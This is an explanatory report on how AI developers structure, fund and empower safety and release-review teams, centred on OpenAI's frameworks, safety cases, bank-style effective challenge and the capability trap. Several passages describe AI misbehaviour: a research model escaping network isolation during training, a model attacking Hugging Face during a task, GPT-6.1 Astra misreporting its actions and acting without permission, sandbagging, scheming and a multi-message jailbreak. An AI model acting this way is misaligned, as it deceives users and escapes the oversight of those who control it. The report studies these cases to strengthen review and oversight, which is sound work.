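# How AI developers fund, credit and empower internal safety and release-review teams

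## What internal safety and release-review teams do

Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, employ people to find out what a new model can do, reduce the harm it could cause, and advise on whether anyone should use it. Release review is the internal process that decides whether a model may move to wider use, inside or outside the company. The companies that pay these reviewers earn money by releasing models, and the reviewers' work, when done well, usually prevents harm rather than producing a visible result.

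In a hypothetical case, a tester finds nine days before a launch that the new model, which refuses to explain a dangerous laboratory procedure, will explain it if the user spreads the request over several innocent-looking messages. Engineers retrain the filter that screens such conversations. The tester repeats the attack for two days without success and closes the ticket. The launch goes ahead on schedule, and customers notice nothing. The tester's work is harder to credit than the product team's launch, because the tester can point only to a closed ticket and nobody will ever know whether someone would have found the gap and used it.

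### From training run to release

To train a model, engineers adjust a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts text and code well. They then train it further by rewarding good answers and finished tasks, a stage called reinforcement learning. Internal deployment usually comes next, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often well before the public sees it. The developer then releases the model to customers, sometimes to a small group first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 2026, has a different main protection for each phase: containment in sandboxes (closed computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and defences against misuse and misbehaviour at scale once outsiders have access.

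A review that looks only at public launches would miss risks that arise during training and internal use. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of that statement, reports that OpenAI staff can connect an internally deployed model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack, code and infrastructure. It also describes a research model that, on 20 September 2026, got past its network isolation through a configuration flaw and gained limited internet access while still in training.

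A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists features that recur across companies, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the rules. It also notes that each company's policy is distinct. OpenAI adopted its first framework in December 2023. Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), was still the foundation of OpenAI's approach when the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which relates its practices to Californian and EU law. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a further rewrite was under way.

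A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt when a model reaches it. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets two thresholds in each of three areas. "High" means that the model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Critical" means that the model poses a meaningful risk of creating a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent.

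| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat with no human step |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
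| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months running |

A model at High needs adequate safeguards before deployment and adequate security during development. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, and the 2025 text commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

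A safeguard is any measure that makes a dangerous ability less likely to lead to harm. Developers can train a model to refuse, run software that monitors conversations and blocks some of them, or limit which systems the model can access. They can also limit who can use the model. For example, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, another model at the Critical level, only to a small group of vetted customers.

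### The teams, and which of them decide

Capability evaluators measure what a malicious user could do with a model, so they test it at its strongest. OpenAI has them use a version that almost never refuses, the highest settings and the best available supporting software, so that the results approximate what a determined attacker could achieve. It still treats a single measurement as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. Evaluators run automated tests first. If the results leave doubt, they can turn to slower methods, such as attacks by human experts or studies in a biology laboratory. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report.

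Safeguard teams build the refusals, filters, monitoring and access checks, and someone has to show that these work. OpenAI suggests measuring how long the company takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals), or testing whether someone can open a given number of accounts without detection. A Safeguards Report then matches each plausible route to harm with the safeguards against it and assesses the remaining risk. The tester in the invented case was producing evidence for such a report.

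Alignment researchers study a different failure, in which the model acts against the intentions of its developers or users even though nobody is misusing it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three methods: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of real training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. Each has limits. A model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, sometimes in an unexpected direction. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the scores seem more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a given model will misbehave.

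Security staff protect the model weights and the company's internal systems from both outsiders and insiders. For models at its High capability level, OpenAI calls for strict limits on who can access them, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, and staff on call around the clock to respond to incidents. The other safeguards depend on this work, because a filter on the company's servers has no effect on a stolen copy of the model run elsewhere.

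At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) weighs all this evidence. Top management appoints its members, who are leaders from different parts of the company, for one-year terms. The SAG reads the two reports and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. Like the evaluators and alignment researchers, it only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can do so without the SAG. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. METR points out that every policy is different, so other companies may not follow the same process.

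The way safety teams make their case to decision-makers is also changing. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigour of those older industries will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed. If developers adopt the practice, safety staff will have to make their argument during training, probably well before anyone has committed to a launch date.

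### The three lines model

Banks had to find ways to check their revenue-earning staff long before AI companies did, and most adopted the three lines model. It divides risk work between the people who build and sell products, the people who support and challenge them, and the internal auditors who check both groups and report to the board. The model probably dates from around 2000, and it spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out who would fill each line at an AI company. At the time, he could find no public sign that any leading developer used the model.

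In his scheme, the first line includes a project's research lead. That person is responsible for the model's risks as well as its performance, and might reduce those risks by training on curated data or by giving outsiders access only through a controlled interface. The second line is a risk management team, together with legal and compliance staff. It might advise the researchers on how to attack their own safety filters, and it would challenge them when their precautions look weak. Banks would class such a team as a control function, a unit that checks the units that earn revenue. Internal audit is the third line. Its tasks would include looking for gaps in the company's rules, such as a way for researchers to avoid a compulsory assessment of a model's effects on society.

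Existing safety teams fit this scheme awkwardly. Engineers who build a filter are building part of the product, so they arguably count as builders whatever their job title, while capability evaluators and the SAG look more like checkers. Schuett himself leaned against giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A committee of leaders from across the company also poses a problem, because some members may run units that want the launch.

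The model's wide use is weak evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of respondents reported that their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The scandals it failed to prevent are also only weak evidence against it, because the companies may have implemented it badly. The critics he reviews argue that builders have historically had reasons to put profit ahead of risk, and that checkers are often too close to the builders, lack the skill to question their work, and may not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show. Some critics add that spreading responsibility over three groups lets each rely on the others. Schuett responds that how a company implements the model probably matters more than whether it adopts it. That seems right, but it leaves open what a good implementation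 would look like.

### Effective challenge

The most useful description of what internal safety and release-review teams do comes from US bank supervisors. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) concerned a different kind of model, the quantitative tools banks use to value assets or decide whom to lend to. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, well-informed people who can spot a model's limitations and get it changed.

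The supervisors said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives to challenge are stronger when the challengers are separate from the developers and when pay and company culture support challenging. Competence means having the technical knowledge to do the analysis, and a set of St. Louis Fed slides adds knowledge of the business concerned. Influence means that somebody acts on the findings. It comes from explicit authority, standing within the organisation and the backing of senior managers. According to the slides, independence on the organisation chart is not enough by itself.

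According to the 2011 text, people who use a model in their own business do question it, but they seldom dispute a result that favours them. An AI product team is likewise more likely to contest a test that delays its launch than one that clears it. Errors that make a product look safer than it is will mostly go unnoticed unless someone outside the team has the job of looking for them.

The Federal Reserve and two other bank supervisors jointly decided to replace SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, through the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but describes it in terms of expertise, independence, and standing and influence. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new text, and generative and agentic AI are outside its scope. Neither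 version ever bound AI developers as such, so applying effective challenge to them means borrowing the idea from banking. The 2011 wording is more useful for judging a safety team because it includes pay and culture among the conditions for effective challenge, while the 2026 definition requires only enough independence to stay objective.

Inside an AI company, the three conditions depend on credit, funding and authority. Reviewers have an incentive to press an unwelcome finding if pay and promotion reward them for it. Competence begins with hiring but depends largely on budget, because even a skilled evaluator cannot do the analysis without enough computing power, colleagues and time before the launch. Influence depends on who can hold a release and what happens when the chief executive disagrees. The tester with nine days to go needed a reason to try one more attack, two days and the computing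 power to check the repair, and enough standing to have engineers retrain a filter so close to launch. If the tester had lacked that standing, the company would have documented the fault correctly but shipped the model without fixing it.

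## Setting out the steps from training run to release

A written review procedure settles in advance who must be told when a tester finds a fault shortly before a launch, which document must record it, and whether the launch can go ahead while the fault is unresolved. OpenAI has published rules for the whole sequence, from the event that starts a review to the checks that follow a release. The rules specify fairly precisely who acts and what they must write down, but set almost no deadlines before a launch, so it is often unclear what happens when a test or report is not ready in time.

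### What starts a review

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires staff to review a new or updated deployment if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the risk. This includes frontier models that OpenAI plans to release and AI agents that are substantially more capable than earlier systems, even if only OpenAI's own staff will use them. An old model needs a new review if the company changes the conditions of its use, for example by letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or by publishing its weights. A minor update also needs a review if it turns out to be much more capable than expected.

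Fine-tuning can be as important as a launch, because customers may be able to train away the refusals that the original approval relied on. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) mostly advises, but it decides whether the rules cover a model when that is unclear. It also approves the threat models, which are written accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm.

Most of these triggers depend on someone planning a deployment, and by then the model may already have been running for months. OpenAI can review a model earlier, at a checkpoint during training, if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. That works only if someone makes the forecast and gets it roughly right.

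A review trigger tied to training itself would depend less on foresight. In December 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that companies agree on a series of capability limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, they would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts how a text continues, and other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories would find it hard to compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. These objections matter less inside a single company, where a review team could use such a measure as an early alarm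 without waiting for an industry standard.

### Testing what the model can do

Before running the automated tests, OpenAI's staff choose a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Choosing it in advance makes an unwelcome result harder to dismiss. For biological weapons, specialists have written tests for five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. The evaluators send the Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), with any observations that affect how to read the results.

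The SAG considers the scores alongside all the other evidence, including how reliable the tests are. It then concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, concludes that it has not, or asks for a deeper investigation. Imperfect tests make judgement unavoidable, but a group in a hurry could use that judgement to argue away a high score. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The 2025 framework takes a similar approach to sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it would in real use. If evaluators cannot overcome the problem, they can work from a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

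OpenAI says it has followed this practice in particular cases. A company writing its own procedure could make it a rule that an unfinished or inconclusive test counts as a positive result. The stronger safeguards would then apply until the evaluators had finished, and a late test would delay the product instead of leaving the reviewers without evidence. If tests were often late for reasons unrelated to the model, the rule would cause needless delays, which gives managers a reason to hire enough evaluators. OpenAI also reduces delay by starting work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold.

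### From a safeguards report to a safety case

Once a model has crossed a threshold, reviewers must ask what would stop it from doing harm. OpenAI's staff decide how to measure each safeguard in the Safeguards Report and how well it must perform. For every route to severe harm, they must support at least one claim from a short list. Against malicious users, they can argue that the model will reliably refuse, that monitors will catch misuse before it does unacceptable damage, or that only trustworthy people will have access. Against a misaligned model, they can argue that it cannot carry out the task alone, that it reliably follows human values or its instructions, that overseers will catch it, or that it lacks the permissions to cause harm.

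Some of the evidence that OpenAI suggests is demanding to produce. Testers can train a deliberately hostile agent and measure how often the monitors catch it. They can also run a "canary" test, in which the model faces a simpler version of the company's security controls that is easier to break. If the model fails to break it, the real controls are more likely to hold. The Safeguards Report must also state its own limitations. Most releases need few new safeguards because staff can reuse those from earlier models, so the report is probably quick to write except in the cases that matter most.

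OpenAI did not always give this argument so much weight. The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions* reported in December 2023 that, under its first rules, the company would release only models it rated "low" or "medium" for risk. The 2025 version dropped those two levels. It also stopped rerunning the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, a practice OpenAI now calls flawed. A clean result from such a test may show only that the testers did not find the right prompt. The change was probably an improvement, but it means OpenAI can release a highly dangerous model if someone argues well enough that the safeguards will hold.

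A safety case sets out that argument in full. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie it to a given context. This is essential because an argument that relies on a sealed test environment no longer holds once customers have the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that developers can also use safety cases for decisions about internal deployment.

Safety cases for frontier models usually rest on one of three arguments, summarised in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). These are inability (the model lacks the dangerous capability), control (safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it) and alignment (the model is unlikely to attempt harm). Inability is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working as models improve. For a model at OpenAI's Critical level, reviewers need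 a control argument, an alignment argument or both.

A Safeguards Report can contain most of the same evidence as a safety case. The main advantage of a safety case is that it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. If nobody has tested a safeguard, a checklist may show no problem, whereas a safety case has a visible gap in its argument. This also deals with lateness, provided the company doesn't let a model move on until its case is finished.

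So far OpenAI has set out these steps mainly for training. Its September 2026 guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They include keeping unalterable records of agents' actions and setting a level of test awareness (the model's recognition that it is being tested) beyond which a run may not continue. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

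That last rule deals with lateness better than anything else in OpenAI's documents, because work stops if nobody responds. OpenAI has started using the guidelines but expects to change them, and it is too early to judge how often a leader will use the veto.

### Recommendation, decision and appeal

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) bases its recommendation on a release on the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report and the existing risk from other companies' models. OpenAI expects the group to keep any further demands as targeted and undisruptive as it can. The chair decides the group's position when necessary. Top management appoints the chair and expects the role to rotate.

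A developer that counts other companies' models when it measures risk can argue that a rival's model already poses the danger, so stricter safeguards would achieve little. OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements on this ground, but it must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk against their competitors, and warn that the practice could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's conditions would slow such a decline, but companies could still lower their standards in small steps as each responds to the others.

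OpenAI lets the chief executive decide without the SAG so that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by never finishing its work. This is a reasonable worry, but the rule also means that a launch need not wait for a late review. OpenAI has a fast track for urgent risks but does not guarantee the SAG a minimum time to read an ordinary report. A company could prevent stalling and still protect the review by giving reviewers a fixed number of working days once they have a complete file. If the chief executive wanted to launch sooner, the company could treat that as overruling the reviewers and require a written reason.

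The board can reverse the chief executive's decision, but the 2025 rules do not give the SAG a right to take a disagreement to the directors. The 2023 plan sent the SAG's recommendations to Altman and the board, according to The Straits Times. The current text names only the company's leadership as the recipient and provides for the SSC to have "visibility into processes". An appeal is much more likely if every overruled recommendation reaches the directors automatically. Otherwise somebody has to tell them, and the people best placed to tell them work for the executive who made the decision.

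| Decision at OpenAI | Who prepares or recommends | Who decides | Who oversees or can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a covered model | SAG | Chief executive or designate | The board can reverse the decision; the SSC can review it |
| Continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run (September 2026 guidelines) | Executives in charge of the run answer for the safety case | Several senior leaders from research and safety | Any one of these leaders can veto the run |
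| Changing the *Preparedness Framework* | SAG | Chief executive or designate | The board can reverse the decision |
| Changing the *Frontier Governance Framework* | SAG, senior safety, security and legal staff, or executives | The legal function determines which updates are necessary | The SSC and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee material changes |

At Google DeepMind, by contrast, corporate councils review and approve the plan for responding to a model that has reached an alert threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025). They include an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. Anthropic's policy at the time was to escalate high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. A third version of that policy took effect in February 2026.

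A single decision-maker is easy to hold to account, but if that person is the chief executive, they are also responsible for revenue. A council can reduce this conflict of interest if enough of its members have no stake in the launch. It can also make responsibility unclear, since each member can blame the others. A company that uses a council should probably still name one person who signs the decision.

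### The record, and the watch after release

For each model it approves, OpenAI records why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. These conditions are easy to neglect but very useful to record. Suppose reviewers approve a model partly because it can only hold conversations. If the record includes that condition, a product manager who later connects the model to customers' email accounts can see that the approval no longer applies.

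OpenAI also keeps the reports sent to the SAG and a record of the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, although OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive material. For major releases, the company publishes its tests and its reasons for going ahead, sometimes with parts removed. An internal summary is useful even when a public one exists, because the staff who ran the tests are most likely to notice if their findings changed as they were passed up the company.

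Further training, a new connection to other systems or a serious incident can undermine the reasoning behind a model's release after it is out. Where EU rules apply, OpenAI then reassesses the risks and updates its Model Report, which records its assessment. For its most capable models, it also considers every six months whether to update the report. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is at least about as safe as before, or if a more capable one is due in less than a month. The last exception saves work on a model that customers will soon leave, but it works only if the replacement arrives on time.

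OpenAI learns of possible incidents through automated monitoring, reports from staff and users, regulators and the press. Its response teams look for the root cause and fix it, and they may hold a retrospective to record the lessons. A company setting up a similar process should make the retrospective compulsory for serious incidents, since busy teams tend to skip optional ones. For some risks, work after release is the main defence. OpenAI thinks, for example, that monitoring after release protects against influence campaigns better than testing beforehand. The company promises that if there is good evidence its safeguards are failing, it will check that evidence and review the safeguards. It does not specify when it would withdraw a model, and a review team should decide this before such a case arises.

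The two frameworks also define severe harm differently. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the thousands of deaths or injuries in the *Preparedness Framework*. Reviewers therefore need to record which standard a finding concerns, because a model could be acceptable under one and still need work under the other.

### Why the review has to come before internal deployment

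Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that reaches the High level in biology needs protection against misuse before outsiders get access. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. For a model that reaches High in AI self-improvement, the framework requires only security controls, which is surprising because a model that speeds up AI research will do much of its most important work inside the company.

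*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal deployment needs its own review. Models used inside a company may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version, and staff may use them to automate AI research. The report's main concern is a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could gain access to resources, influence later systems, or take over work from the safety researchers who are supposed to check it. A review just before public release would come too late to prevent this, and it might rely on tests the model had helped to write.

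As a remedy, Stix and colleagues propose that developers test for scheming before internal use and write a system card (a document describing the model, its tests and its safeguards) at that stage too. Access would depend on what each person needs. Two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, would supervise these decisions and enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review. The proposal draws on the handling of dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, where regulators restrict what researchers may do long before there is a product to sell.

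When they wrote, there was very little public information about internal deployment, so their case rested on reasoning about what could happen. There is also a good argument for giving staff early access to a model, because ordinary use reveals faults that tests miss. Tiered access addresses this objection fairly well. A few people can use the model under close monitoring while the review continues, and the review can use their experience as evidence.

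Events in 2026 strengthened the case for early review and suggested that even internal deployment is late for a first review. In July, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. The September escape, which OpenAI described in its November policy statement, happened during training. Under that policy, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before outsiders get it. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, has teams of its strongest models try to break out, and monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.

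OpenAI's decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the SAG, under the SSC's oversight. This is weaker than the 2025 framework, under which the SAG reviews every covered deployment. OpenAI did not create the two bodies that Stix and colleagues proposed. An advantage of using the same group throughout is that its members already know the model when the launch approaches. But they are also likely to be busiest with launches, so a company that chooses this arrangement should name somebody who must sign before internal use begins.

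A decision to stop also has to take effect quickly. According to IT之家, OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own switch.

### How twelve developers' frameworks compare

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. They gave quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

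The gap was widest in governance, where the same combination of best practices would have scored 75% and the median developer scored 20%. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero. Anthropic scored 75% because it described such a role in detail, and Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say or a veto.

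These scores rate documents, so a company with an excellent auditor would score zero if its framework did not mention one, and a company could score well on promises that it later broke. The study checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. The criteria come from an earlier risk management proposal by some of the same people, so other assessors might have weighted them differently. The scores predate OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and the current version of Anthropic's policy.

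Even so, the governance result is useful to anyone setting up a review. Nobody yet knows how to measure some risks of frontier AI, but developers can appoint a risk executive or an internal auditor without any new science, as other industries have done for decades. Developers already borrow from one another. OpenAI says that its two reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework partly shaped its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

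### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI first had to apply its rules to a model near the Critical level in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, and assessed each task before letting it resume. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra until stricter security was in place, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

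In a fuller account on 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its largest planned run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. Live monitoring now covered all use of Astra with tools, adding an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Some Astra training and testing already met the new security standard, but a large share of the work was waiting for secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into them first, which was sensible because stopping that research would delay the evidence needed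 to end the pause.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. But the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the rewrite was still in progress, so the company was deciding what to do with Astra while revising the document meant to guide that decision. OpenAI also let work resume wherever an environment met the new security standard. That may have been reasonable, especially as the August finding was preliminary, but outsiders could not easily tell whether it satisfied the 2025 commitment to halt development at the Critical level. A review team can avoid this problem by writing the rules for the next threshold as soon as a model crosses the current one.

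OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and released GPT-6 Astra early that month. The SSC could review the release, but the 2025 rules did not require its approval. After the research model escaped on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The company later said that it had lost ground to competitors by halting, and that it had chosen to halt without knowing whether they applied comparable standards.

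Within days of the escape, OpenAI also cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over a different problem. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

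The cancellation is good evidence that alignment tests can affect a release at OpenAI. The three areas in its 2025 framework concern dangerous capabilities, and GPT-6.1 Astra might have passed a review limited to those, since its predecessor was already on the market and the new faults were in the model's behaviour. The cancellation is weaker evidence that reviewers can stop a launch against commercial pressure. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A model that misleads customers and exceeds their instructions is a poor product as well as a risk, so safety and product staff both had reason to oppose the release.

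OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and for later GPT-6 models. The next review will therefore have to establish whether the faults came from the cancelled model's final training or were already in the base. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, IT之家 reports, training teams should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models' answers, so that they can remove its influence if necessary. Without a list of these uses, a company that cancels a release may still pass some of the model's faults on to the next one.

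## Why preventing harm earns little credit

A developer can require every step of a release review and still give reviewers little reason to do the work well. Managers under pressure take time away from prevention because the consequences come later. Serious incidents are so rare that the year's record usually looks the same whether reviews were good or useless. Managers tend to base bonuses on what they can count, and people are quicker to thank someone who fixes a problem than someone who prevents one. Most of the research on these problems comes from factories, economic theory and elections, but interviews with staff at technology companies suggest that similar problems occur there.

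### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, tried to explain why companies neglect prevention even when everyone agrees that it is worthwhile. Over ten years they did more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries including semiconductors, chemicals, oil and cars. An engineer at a car company made the remark that became their title.

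In Repenning and Sterman's model, a team's output is the number of hours it works multiplied by its capability, meaning how much it gets done in an hour. Capability builds up when people spend time on maintenance, training and better methods, and it decays when they stop. For a safety team, it would include test suites that still run, well-tuned monitors and staff who know the systems. These probably decay fast at an AI company, since Repenning and Sterman expect improvements to wear off sooner where products and people change often.

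When output falls short of a target, managers can press people to work longer, which helps at once (the "work harder" loop). They can also press people to improve their methods (the "work smarter" loop), but this takes months to help, or several years for work as complex as product development. Longer hours soon reach a limit. Staff then find time by skipping maintenance, training or documentation (the "shortcuts" loop), and output rises because capability has not yet declined. When capability does decline, the team misses its target again and cuts prevention further. Repenning and Sterman call this the "reinvestment" loop, and a team is in a capability trap when the loop works against it in this way. The loop can also work in a team's favour, because a more productive team has more time for improvement.

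Suppose a team spends 20% of its time on prevention and produces 80 units a month. If it stops all preventive work, its output immediately rises to 100 units a month, but its capability then falls by 5% a month.

| Months after the cut | Monthly output | Total output compared with keeping prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | +20 |
| 1 | 95 | +35 |
| 2 | 90 | +45 |
| 3 | 86 | +51 |
| 4 | 81 | +52 |
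| 5 | 77 | +50 |
| 9 | 63 | +3 |
| 10 | 60 | −18 |

Monthly output drops below its original level five months after the cut to prevention, but total output stays higher than it would have been without the cut until the tenth month. A manager who changes jobs within nine months of the cut therefore leaves with a better record than one who protected prevention. The next manager inherits the problem and has to reduce output further before it can recover. Returning 20% of the team's time to prevention after five months would first cut output from 77 units to 62.

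Managers often draw the opposite lesson from experience. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a team that needs six more productive hours from each person every week. Under pressure, staff find two of those hours by taking fewer breaks and the other four by dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees only the six extra hours and concludes that the staff had been slacking, so the pressure seems three times as effective as it was. When capability declines months later, the manager blames the staff again. Repenning and Sterman call this the "self-confirming attribution error".

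Staff make the error worse by hiding problems. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because they all overstated their progress and hoped somebody else's faults would come out first. Companies also tend to promote people who rescue troubled projects, and those people then favour others like themselves. The same could easily happen at an AI company, where a manager may blame an evaluator for delivering results late when the cause was that nobody had time to maintain the test suite.

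In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best companies in its industry, but its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Years of cost-cutting had reduced planned maintenance, so mechanics spent their days on breakdowns. A team at the company modelled the problem and turned the model into a game in which staff ran an imaginary plant and saw the consequences of their choices within hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% in plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% in 23 comparable plants that did not. Company-wide cost-cutting later took people away from the programme and limited its growth.

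BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, introduced the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers carried on because they had seen the same thing happen in the game. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell by three quarters. Members of one team had known for eight years how to stop the waste of butane. They did it in two weeks for $5,000, which saved $1.5 million a year.

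These results are encouraging, but plants that volunteer for a programme may already have better managers, and many of the Lima figures come from people who worked on the project. The cases are stronger evidence for the trap than for the game as a way out of it. Both companies could also see whether prevention was working, because pumps break often enough for them to count the failures.

### What a run of safe releases can show

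A release-review team tries to prevent events so rare that counting them is almost useless for judging its work. Suppose that 2% of a company's releases would cause a serious incident without review, and that review cuts this to 0.8%. Review would then prevent 60% of serious incidents, an excellent result. But the chance of ten releases in a row without a serious incident would rise only from 82% (0.98¹⁰) to 92% (0.992¹⁰).

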